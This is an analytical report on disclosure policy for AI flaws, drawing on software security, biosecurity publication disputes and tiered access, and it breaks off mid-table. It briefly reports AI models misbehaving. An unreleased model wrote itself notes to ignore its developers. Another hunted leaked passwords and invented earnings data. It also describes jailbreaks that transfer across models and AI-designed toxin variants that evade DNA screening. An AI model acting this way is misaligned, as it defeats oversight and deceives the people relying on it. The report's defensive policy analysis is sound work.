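In 2026 many of the people who receive vulnerability reports cannot respond much faster. By mid-November researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the average flaw has not so far become more dangerous.

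Large companies are releasing far more fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, are having a harder time. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down, eWeek reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

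Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws, which lists undisclosed ones only as hashes. VulnCheck has counted the entries more than once. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a count from around September, when 202 of 26,153 findings were marked as fixed and another 2,096 had been reported to maintainers. By November the figures were 217 and 4,866, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Reports awaiting a confirmed fix had therefore increased by 2,770 and fixes by 15.

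The ledger probably understates the repairs. Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk, and the company reported 421 fixes on its own dashboard at the time of the earlier count. Many of the reports were also less than 90 days old. Even so, the backlog is large, and Anthropic says its own human review is what limits how many findings it can pass on.

Suppose a volunteer project can repair ten flaws a month, and an AI company reports 100 on the same day and will publish them after 90 days. The volunteers repair 30 in time, and the other 70 become public with no patch. The deadline doesn't speed up the repairs because the volunteers were already working as fast as they could. In the harm formula, publication raises the chance that an attack succeeds without shortening the time the flaw stays open.

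Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker at this scale. It depends on vendors fixing most flaws on time, so that only a handful are published unpatched, and on attackers needing a lot of skilled work to turn a report into an attack. The Firefox results in Anthropic's September system card suggest that this work is becoming much easier for anyone who can use such a model without safeguards.

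Holding reports back is risky too. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had presumably found those flaws, and attackers with a similar model could find others.

A company that can generate thousands of reports could instead send them at a rate the project can handle, starting with the most severe flaws and attaching a tested patch to each report. Ranking flaws by severity requires better judgement than Claude has shown. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers scored, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. For volunteers, it would be sensible to start the countdown to disclosure when they have the capacity to take a report, unless attackers are already using the flaw. I would keep the ordinary deadline for companies with paid security staff, because they could otherwise cite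 a backlog to delay disclosure indefinitely.

### How flaws in AI models differ

Researchers have already applied a software disclosure deadline to an AI model. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. The deadline gave OpenAI time to block that request, but this is less than a software patch usually achieves, because the model would still have memorised the text and a different request might extract it.

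The developer of a hosted model can change its filters for every user at once, so a partial fix can be ready within days. This makes a long delay before public disclosure harder to justify than it is for a processor flaw. Existing copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix, so delaying public disclosure does little good unless the researcher can warn the people who run them.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to develop strings of text that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, much less often, Anthropic's Claude. They told the companies before publishing. Software researchers disagree about how widely to share a warning. CERT/CC tells any trusted party who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose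 products are unaffected. Project Zero normally refuses to tell third parties, because it has seen wide sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

CERT/CC's approach seems better for a jailbreak, since each developer has to build its own defence. But somebody has to decide who counts as a developer. Telling everyone who offers a modified open-weight model would involve too many people to keep the attack secret, while telling only five large companies would leave the other developers to learn about it from the press.

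Developers and researchers may not agree that a flaw exists. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with software makers about how serious a flaw is. If a vendor refuses to fix one, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the refusal. People agree much less about how a chatbot should behave. Developers might disagree, for example, about whether a model that praises a bad business plan is faulty or friendly. Hall and colleagues warn against copying security's procedures exactly, partly because a flaw in a model can affect people whose interests conflict, such as its users and the people whose data it learned from.

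### Reporting flaws without being sued

Researchers also need permission to look for flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI flaw reporting lagged far behind software security, and made three proposals. Researchers would use a standard report form and agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce and sort the reports. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with legal safe harbours for researchers. A shared centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

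A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its research rules. To be of much use for AI, it also has to protect them from account bans. Someone testing whether a model will help with a weapon looks the same as someone who wants the weapon, so an automated system may ban both. Without protection, the threat of a ban stops careful researchers from testing but doesn't stop criminals, who can open another account.

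The promise does create a security risk, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher after a filter catches him. A developer can limit this risk by requiring prompt reports, forbidding testers from keeping or spreading harmful output, and asking them to register before they try the most dangerous requests. Registration would exclude some people who find flaws by accident, so I think it should be required only for high-risk testing.

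The shared centre is probably the hardest proposal to carry out. It would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so it would need better security than most small organisations have. CERT/CC shows that a coordinator can work for software, but it mostly handles flaws that somebody will eventually patch. An AI centre might have to keep some flaws secret indefinitely.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

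Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, is an attempt to write rules for evaluators that account for these differences. It divides flaws into two categories.

A security vulnerability is a flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could soon exploit to do real harm, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. This definition covers ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first, and for publicly available systems it generally waits no more than 60 days before telling the public. Transluce and the developer can agree to a longer wait if the developer is making an honest effort. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

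Behavioural flaws include most other problems with how a model acts, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to implement it in time, and whether keeping the flaw secret would protect people or only keep them from choosing a safer product.

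One of the policy's exceptions, for information hazards, lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody can feasibly patch the system. The table shows how I expect Transluce to handle four invented cases.

| Flaw | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A web address exposes other users' conversations | Tell the developer, then publish within 60 days |
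| A chatbot encourages users' delusions | Publish quickly, perhaps with no advance notice |
| One phrase defeats the biology filters of three hosted models | Tell all three developers; publish within 60 days but leave out the phrase |
| An open-weight model gives detailed help with a nerve agent | Tell the developer and hosting platforms; publish a general warning at most |

The third case shows a problem with the policy's definition of a security vulnerability. The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it also requires a security vulnerability to have a specific, feasible fix, which many jailbreaks lack. If the filters' makers cannot find a fix, Transluce would have to treat the jailbreak as a behavioural flaw or use the information hazard exception. Either choice is defensible, but the first would allow Transluce to publish the jailbreak immediately, while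 the second would allow it to withhold it permanently.

The exception is still necessary. A deadline is a threat to publish, and it makes sense only if publishing would be tolerable. Publishing would be intolerable in the nerve agent case, and the developer knows that. Transluce would have to put pressure on the developer in some other way, such as announcing that a serious flaw exists and when it reported the flaw, as Project Zero now does. Even that is riskier for a chatbot than for an image library, because people without technical skills can start trying phrases as soon as they hear that one works.

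Transluce's policy has two more exceptions. Transluce may skip advance notice for developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to offer such a safe harbour. A confidentiality agreement can also override Transluce's policy altogether. Evaluators usually have to sign one to get privileged access of the sort OpenAI gave Transluce in November, so the public may be least able to rely on the policy when evaluators have the most access.

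Other evaluators may soon have similar policies. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce reports that evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy under requirement 5.4. Developers would then know the rules before an evaluation started. But the rules could vary widely between evaluators, and a developer able to choose its evaluator might prefer one with a longer deadline.

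### When the developer finds the flaw itself

OpenAI has set deadlines for disclosing its own models' misbehaviour. On 16 September 2026 it described six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote itself notes to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to other services, then invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures.

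*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's new procedure for disclosing such incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to report a case within 6 business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Employees who think the company is wrongly keeping an incident quiet can appeal to senior leaders.

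The targets are short by software standards, but reasonable. An account of a model hiding its mistakes gives an attacker little help, and other developers can immediately check for the same behaviour. Cases involving other companies need more time because a model that breaks into someone's system may have used a flaw the owner has not yet repaired. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's models had exploited vulnerabilities, and publishing the full story within six days could have shown criminals how to do the same.

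OpenAI decides each case's track, and nobody outside the company can start the count of days. Project Zero's deadline works because the finder can publish without the vendor's consent. OpenAI's targets are voluntary, so the main check is that an employee who has been overruled may complain to the people who overruled her. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers. Those criteria would help if they specified when the count begins.

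### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

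The company and the researcher could each sincerely believe they were right. Bug bounty rules usually list which systems researchers may test and how far they may go, and a researcher who breaks them may lose the safe harbour. But a company writes those rules for its own convenience as well as its customers' safety, and it can leave out the systems that would embarrass it most. Research standards are looser, and no single body writes them. Third-party software complicates matters further, because Anthropic cannot give permission to attack another company's product.

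Cathedral's evidence was also part of the alleged offence. A researcher who finds a way into a system but goes no further does little harm, but the company can then say that nothing valuable was exposed. Opening files such as salary records would prove that the flaw was serious, but only by reading other people's private information. Cathedral benefits if the intrusion looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor.

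CERT/CC partly remedies such disagreements by publishing its own assessment of a flaw together with the vendor's statement, even when the vendor disputes the assessment. A neutral body that had examined the records of the Cathedral intrusion could have done the same, and could have told customers what the agents reached without revealing how they got in. Developers should also write rules specifically for AI agents, including when an agent must stop and wait for a person, because an agent can get from the first weakness to the payroll in twelve hours while its operators are asleep.

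## Publication of dangerous biological research

Software researchers can usually expect a patch before they publish a vulnerability. Biologists who learn how to make a virus more dangerous often have no comparable fix to wait for, because a new vaccine takes months or years and nobody can withdraw a method once other laboratories have read it. Biologists have therefore argued for longer than AI developers about what to do when no fix is expected.

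### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread between humans. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

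Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done similar work with a milder virus. He put one H5N1 gene into the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. The hybrid virus infected ferrets through the air but killed none of them, according to a New York Times report quoted on the blog emptywheel. The US government had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

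The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the H5N1 papers. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the conclusions but remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted health officials to learn that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had not known until then, but it thought the full papers would let others build such a virus. Under the plan, certain authorised researchers would still receive the full papers.

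The board had no legal power over the journals. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* found no case before the board's request in which scientists withheld publicly funded results over such risks after submitting them to a journal.

### Why the board changed its mind

After a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned both authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and received a classified security briefing.

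This time NSABB members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's main reasons. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not help anyone cause a pandemic soon. The mutations could help surveillance laboratories recognise dangerous strains in birds. And other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding information that could protect them. Indonesia had already stopped sharing H5N1 samples in 2007 in a dispute over who would benefit from them.

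The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared as lethal as ordinary H5N1, and that his paper would immediately help an attacker. They also doubted that surveillance laboratories could use the mutations quickly, because existing systems were too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Members who had read the same papers and heard the same briefing thus disagreed about a basic fact, which suggests that closer study by experts may not settle such questions.

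The reversal also had a practical reason. "They found out they couldn't make redaction work," the board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths*, because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. In its report, the board treats this as a problem for the future rather than a reason for its vote. Berns's account is probably part of the explanation, since redacting a paper makes little sense if nobody can deliver the missing details.

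*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

### Why no system for restricted access existed

The board said that many of the obstacles were legal but did not list them. Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify research where national security required control. Classifying the papers would have kept them from most foreign flu laboratories, including Fouchier's own. No established category allowed a health official in Egypt to read a paper that was withheld from the public.

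Public records law also made it difficult to limit the full papers to approved readers. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and unclassified flu data doesn't clearly fit any of its exemptions. An agency that kept the full papers might therefore have had to release them to anyone who asked. California avoided this problem by exempting AI incident reports from its public records law in advance.

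Export controls made foreign access even harder. US rules generally exempt research that scientists publish or intend to publish. Once the researchers agreed to withhold their methods, the exemption might no longer cover those methods, and sending them to a laboratory abroad could require a licence. The Dutch government went further and insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012, and then spent years disputing in court whether he had needed it.

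Even without these laws, someone would have had to decide who could read the research. Flu laboratories in many countries had a good claim to see the mutations, and a long list of approved recipients makes a leak likely, as Meta found with LLaMA.

### Botulinum toxin and horsepox

In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. They thought existing antitoxins would not work well against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* consulted several government agencies, then agreed that the scientists could publish their findings but withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available. Later tests showed that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence was public by early 2015.

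Before publication, the researchers and the journal quietly agreed to keep the toxin's sequence secret for as long as a particular condition lasted. However, their case for secrecy relied on a scientific claim that other laboratories could not easily check without the sequence. If more of them had been able to study the toxin, they might have discovered sooner that the secrecy was unnecessary.

David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from DNA they had ordered by mail. The team and its commercial partner, Tonix, wanted to use the virus in a vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated in the 1970s. Critics objected that publishing the method would help someone rebuild smallpox. At least two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The journal's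 own committee had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Before the paper was published, Evans had told a WHO committee of his success and the press had reported it, so critics could contest only the release of the details. The case also shows that one journal's refusal achieves little. If each journal has an 80% chance of refusing a paper, independently of the others, an author who tries three journals has about a 49% chance of publishing, and one who tries ten has about an 89% chance. The most permissive editor effectively decides for everyone, unless editors agree on a common rule or the funder sets conditions before the work starts.

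### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous requests, mostly by comparing them with known toxins and viruses. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could defeat this screening by rewriting a toxin's sequence in a way meant to preserve its shape, which largely determines what a protein does. The team called this "paraphrasing".

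The full study covered 72 proteins. In a Microsoft Research podcast, co-author James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience explains that 62 were toxins under export controls or of similar concern and 10 came from viruses. The team generated about 76,000 variants on computers and tested whether the screening software flagged them. The team predicted each variant's structure to estimate which were most likely to work, but made none of them in a laboratory.

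Before the fix, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025) reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the variants, and that detection of ricin variants fell to zero in some cases. After the fix, average detection rose to 72%, and the tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the share still missed at about 3%, probably counting only the variants most likely to work. The 72% average is less worrying than it sounds because many of the missed variants would probably have been harmless.

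The team kept the problem private while companies repaired their software:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Variants of ricin pass screening at two large DNA companies |
| Within about two weeks | The main screening tools get a first fix |
| Following months | The team tests more proteins and improves the fix in confidence |
| About July 2024 | It tells DNA companies worldwide through their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium |
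| December 2024 | It posts an early version of the paper, without many of the details |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes a fuller version |

Deciding what to publish took much longer than the repair, between a year and a half and nearly two years according to Wittmann. Officials and biosecurity experts gave the team contradictory advice. One US biosecurity official, holding an early draft, told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The reviewers for *Science*, however, wanted details that the team had left out. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because nobody could have reproduced the study from it.

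### Access through IBBIS

The researchers published the paper and entrusted the most sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and another co-author, says they asked how each item would help someone who could already set up the same open-source tools. They sorted what remained into three tiers. The first contains the rewritten sequences, the second also shows which ones the software caught, and the third contains the code that produced the sequences. The second is more dangerous than the first because it would spare an attacker from testing the sequences.

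Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes the rules for access to the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Material can become public when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme.

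IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and lets them reply, which is more than California law guarantees to readers of a redacted safety framework. But one of IBBIS's staff co-wrote the study and Microsoft paid for the programme, so a scientist who wanted the data to criticise the study would have to ask an organisation with a stake in it.

The arrangement was first reused for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), whose data are also available only through IBBIS. The study tested whether four repaired tools could detect the variants when a customer ordered them in pieces. Two did so reliably without further changes, and updates improved the other two.

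### Why this worked and redaction of the flu papers did not

| | Bird flu papers | Protein study |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | No quick one | A software update within weeks |
| Who needed the details | Flu laboratories in many countries | Makers of screening software and some researchers |
| When the authors planned for secrecy | After they had submitted the papers | Near the start of the project |
| Who would hold the withheld material | No agency was willing | A non-profit with an endowment |

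The most important factor was probably whether the defence could be shared without revealing the details. DNA companies could install the update without seeing the dangerous sequences, but surveillance laboratories needed to know the H5N1 mutations in order to look for them.

Using a non-profit also avoided part of the legal problem, since the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies. IBBIS is still subject to export rules, which can apply to restricted data. Few academic teams have a sponsor that can pay to guard their data indefinitely.

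The fix protects people only where companies use it, and Ticong notes that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist quoted in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), praised the study but pointed out that nobody had tested whether the variants would be toxic. Making them for such a test might breach treaties against biological weapons. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead, and suggested that current AI tools may struggle to design a protein that both works and evades the repaired software.

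### The case against censorship

Many scientists object to any withholding of methods, with good historical grounds. A result that others cannot repeat is closer to an assertion than a finding. The botulinum researchers were wrong about how far their toxin could resist treatment, and secrecy made the mistake harder to catch. Details also make warnings more persuasive. Alexanian says scientists who had signed a pledge on responsible protein design found the Microsoft-led study much more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

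Nobody can reliably predict who will use a result. A committee deciding who needs to know will tend to approve people at famous institutions in rich countries, but the next useful idea may come from a student or a small laboratory close to an outbreak. IBBIS tries to allow for this by accepting an explanation from applicants who have no recognisable affiliation, though these applicants still have to request access.

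A government with the power to censor dangerous methods may also use it to censor embarrassing ones. The NSABB only gave advice, but it gave it to the government that had funded both teams' research, so the teams could not treat it like any other opinion. Fear of censorship or government pressure can also drive scientists away from a subject. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on this kind of H5N1 work, and it lasted about a year.

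*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that Fouchier also thought secrecy would achieve little, because terrorists had much easier options than modifying a flu virus. That may well be true of most terrorists, but the argument is weaker for a state programme with skilled virologists or the rare person who specifically wants a pandemic. It also addresses only deliberate misuse, but a careless laboratory might repeat a published experiment and have an accident.

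The board accepted much of the scientists' case. It supported unrestricted communication unless information could be directly misused to pose a significant and near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The second condition is troublesome because people can claim that almost any pathogen meets it. Still, the objections apply much more strongly to indefinite secrecy imposed by officials than to withholding a specific sequence, for a stated reason, until a stated event. Diggans told a workshop at the National Academies that the field needs more formal norms about what counts as a significant information hazard. Without them, each team has to negotiate its own, as his did for well over a year.

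### What AI evaluators can borrow

In all four cases, the method was more dangerous than the conclusion. Health officials could learn that H5N1 might spread between mammals without learning how to make it do so. An AI evaluator can likewise report that a model gives meaningful help with a weapon while withholding the prompts and answers, as developers already do with some biology test questions. But the reviewers at *Science* were right that a conclusion is hard to trust without its method, so someone outside the team has to see the method.

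Evaluators can also decide before they start what they will withhold. The NSABB said in 2012 that scientists should identify these problems early in their research, not when a paper is ready to publish. For an AI test, that would mean agreeing with the developer in advance on which results will be public, who will hold the transcripts, and what happens if the results are worse than expected. These terms are easier to agree on before either side knows whether the results will embarrass the developer.

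Like the danger in the flu papers, some AI dangers will be impossible to fix, such as an open-weight model that can help someone make a pathogen. For these, the botulinum approach is more useful than a fixed deadline. The evaluator could withhold the prompts until a specific defence exists, and review the decision at set intervals in case that defence never arrives or the information becomes public another way.

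### Where the comparison breaks down

Misuse of synthetic DNA seems to be very rare. Diggans says Twist referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. Anyone with a chatbot account can try a jailbreak, whereas someone with a dangerous DNA sequence still has to get it made and know what to do with it. The value of *a* in the harm formula is therefore much higher for AI safeguards, and an attacker is more likely to find a weakness while a committee is discussing whether to describe it.

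AI results also go out of date faster. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 after about two months, so an evaluator who took two years to agree on a report would be describing a product that few people still used. Diggans similarly complains that the AI tools in his own study were two years old when it appeared, and he wants someone to repeat it every six months. Rapid replacement does make some secrets easier to manage, because a developer can publish the weaknesses of a retired filter once it has checked that the new one does not share them. A method for making a virus, however, stays dangerous for as long as people are vulnerable to the virus.

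Scientists and AI companies also have different motives. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, as most scientists do, because publication brings credit and further funding, and the board's job was to restrain them. AI companies often gain by leaving things out, and their evaluators may have signed confidentiality agreements. A committee that could only recommend redactions would reinforce the company's incentive to withhold information, so it would also need the power to recommend publication over the company's objections. The scientists' arguments against censorship apply especially to an outside researcher whom a developer has told to stay silent.

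## Tiered access: different versions for different readers

A developer can write several versions of a finding, each with the details its readers need, instead of choosing between publishing and suppressing it. The bird flu board wanted this kind of system but found nobody to run it. IBBIS now runs one for protein data. AI companies have used tiered access more for their models than for their documents, and the theory of tiered access also began with models.

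### Structured access and the release gradient

Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that AI researchers had focused too much on what information to publish or conceal. A developer can also let people use a model without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from escaping those rules by retraining the model or building another one like it.

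Shevlane thought that selective disclosure works well for facts but badly for instructions. A government can reveal one fact about its weapons and hide another, but people who know enough to use a dual-use technology for good usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users could find a substitute online and then use the model however they liked. Shevlane added that recipients pass information on and nobody can take it back, whereas a developer can close a user's account.

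*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, use through a website, use through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can restrict several of these to approved people. Solaiman considered this unreliable for downloads, because the developer cannot see whether users share their passwords or send the weights to colleagues. Staged release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

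Giving someone a document is more like letting them download a model than letting them use a hosted one, because the developer cannot take back what the reader has learned. A developer can partly avoid this problem by answering questions instead of handing over text. For example, Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return only the results.

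### One report in four versions

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The model completes 62 of 100 attack tasks with its safeguards off and three with them on. All three succeed because the testers disguised their requests as translation exercises. During the tests, the model also finds six previously unknown flaws in software that hospitals use. The developer could divide its report on these tests as follows.

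| Reader | What the version holds | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Both scores, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the developer's risk rating | Whether to use the model or press for better safeguards |
| Vetted researchers | The public version, the tasks based on long-patched flaws, and the kind of disguise that worked | Whether the scores are sound, and which defences to build |
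| Evaluators | All 100 tasks, transcripts of the three successes, the filter's thresholds, and use of the model without filters | Whether the evidence supports the risk rating |
| Government | The public version, the evaluators' conclusions, the six hospital flaws, and a summary of how the developer protects the weights | Whether to warn hospitals or restrict the release |

Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably influence the reader's decision. By that test, the government should not automatically get the longest version. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals does not need the transcripts, and each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal them. Under the EU Code of Practice, the regulator receives nearly everything, which makes more sense for an office that has to judge the evidence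 itself.

To run a tiered access scheme, the developer needs rules for sorting information and admitting readers, a secure channel, a limit on what readers can share with others, and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

### Sorting the information

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed many maps and other geographic data from public view. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked the research organisation RAND how much such data would help an attacker, and RAND worked out a rule for sorting it.

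*America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) starts with the information attackers need. Attackers choosing a target mainly need to know what is there and where it is, which is easy to find out. To plan the attack, they also need the building's layout, weak points and current security practices. Public maps rarely show these, so an attacker would do better to watch the site or talk to somebody who knows it.

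The researchers then surveyed 465 federal programmes and offices and examined the 629 datasets most likely to describe critical sites. They also checked more than 300 non-federal sources for similar information. At most 37 of the datasets, fewer than 6%, looked useful to an attacker. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) counts four, under 1%, that were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn all four. None of the 629 was essential to an attacker.

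RAND turned its method into three filters. Officials ask whether the information is useful to an attacker, whether he could get it elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting it would outweigh the harm to everyone else. In the cyber example, the scores give an attacker little practical help, so the developer can publish them. The translation disguise is useful, but an attacker might find it by experimenting, so it suits the researchers' version. The transcripts are useful and hard to get elsewhere, and few honest readers need them. The hospital flaws are the hardest to place because they would greatly help an attacker, but hospitals may also need to act on them. The developer should share the details of these flaws with people who can arrange repairs.

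These filters can miss the danger of combining sources. RAND asked whether each dataset was available elsewhere, but the US Justice Department had concluded four years earlier that collecting scattered public facts in one searchable place could itself help an attacker. That worry was reasonable when collecting the facts took weeks, but it probably matters less now that an AI model can do much of the collecting. A company's own figures are still more reliable than those an outsider pieces together.

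Developers also need to set a date or event for moving each item into a version for more readers. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can publish withheld material later but cannot withdraw what it has published. This favours starting with few readers when the danger is uncertain. But the material stays withheld unless somebody revisits the decision. Developers could publish the hospital flaws a month after the patch, as under Project Zero's rules, and the transcripts once a new filter resists the same trick.

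### Admitting readers and hearing appeals

The rules for granting access should depend on what the reader will receive. For the researchers' version, the developer might ask for proof of identity, a short description of the work, and a reference from someone in the field. Evaluators would also have to either show that they can protect transcripts or read them only on the developer's machines.

Even accurate vetting turns away many honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for the researchers' version and 100 of them are malicious. If the vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones, it lets in 10 attackers and rejects 990 honest people, who make up about 92% of all rejections. Appeals are therefore important, and someone other than the person who made the first decision should hear them. The developer should give reasons for rejections, as IBBIS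 does, though it may have to leave out details that would help a fraudster pass next time.

Contracts can forbid readers from sharing what they receive. The developer can also slightly vary the wording of each copy to trace a leaked passage to its source. These variations deter careless and ambitious readers better than they deter spies, who can paraphrase the text.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

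The closest legal precedent is an American law on chemical accidents. After the disaster at Bhopal in India and several large accidents in the United States, Congress required the most dangerous plants to write risk management plans. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, had to make these plans available to the public. Each plan estimated what an accident would do outside the plant, such as how far a toxic cloud would spread and how many people lived within that distance.

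The EPA intended to post the plans of more than 15,000 plants online, hoping public pressure would make the plants safer. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could search anonymously for a target. The EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but people still had the right to request the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress suspended that right for at least a year and told the government to assess the risks and benefits of posting the scenarios online.

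The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explains how the two agencies used these assessments. The evidence of benefit came largely from a public register of toxic emissions. Plants that the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than other plants did, though some critics attributed most of the reductions to economic and technical factors and other regulations. Assessing the risk, the Justice Department found that a terrorist trying to kill as many people as possible would want the distance and population figures. It cited two recent American plots that police had stopped.

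Neither assessment estimated how many lives publication would save or cost, because the data did not exist. The agencies leaned towards caution, partly because the danger would begin at once while safety improvements would take time. They created several levels of access:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
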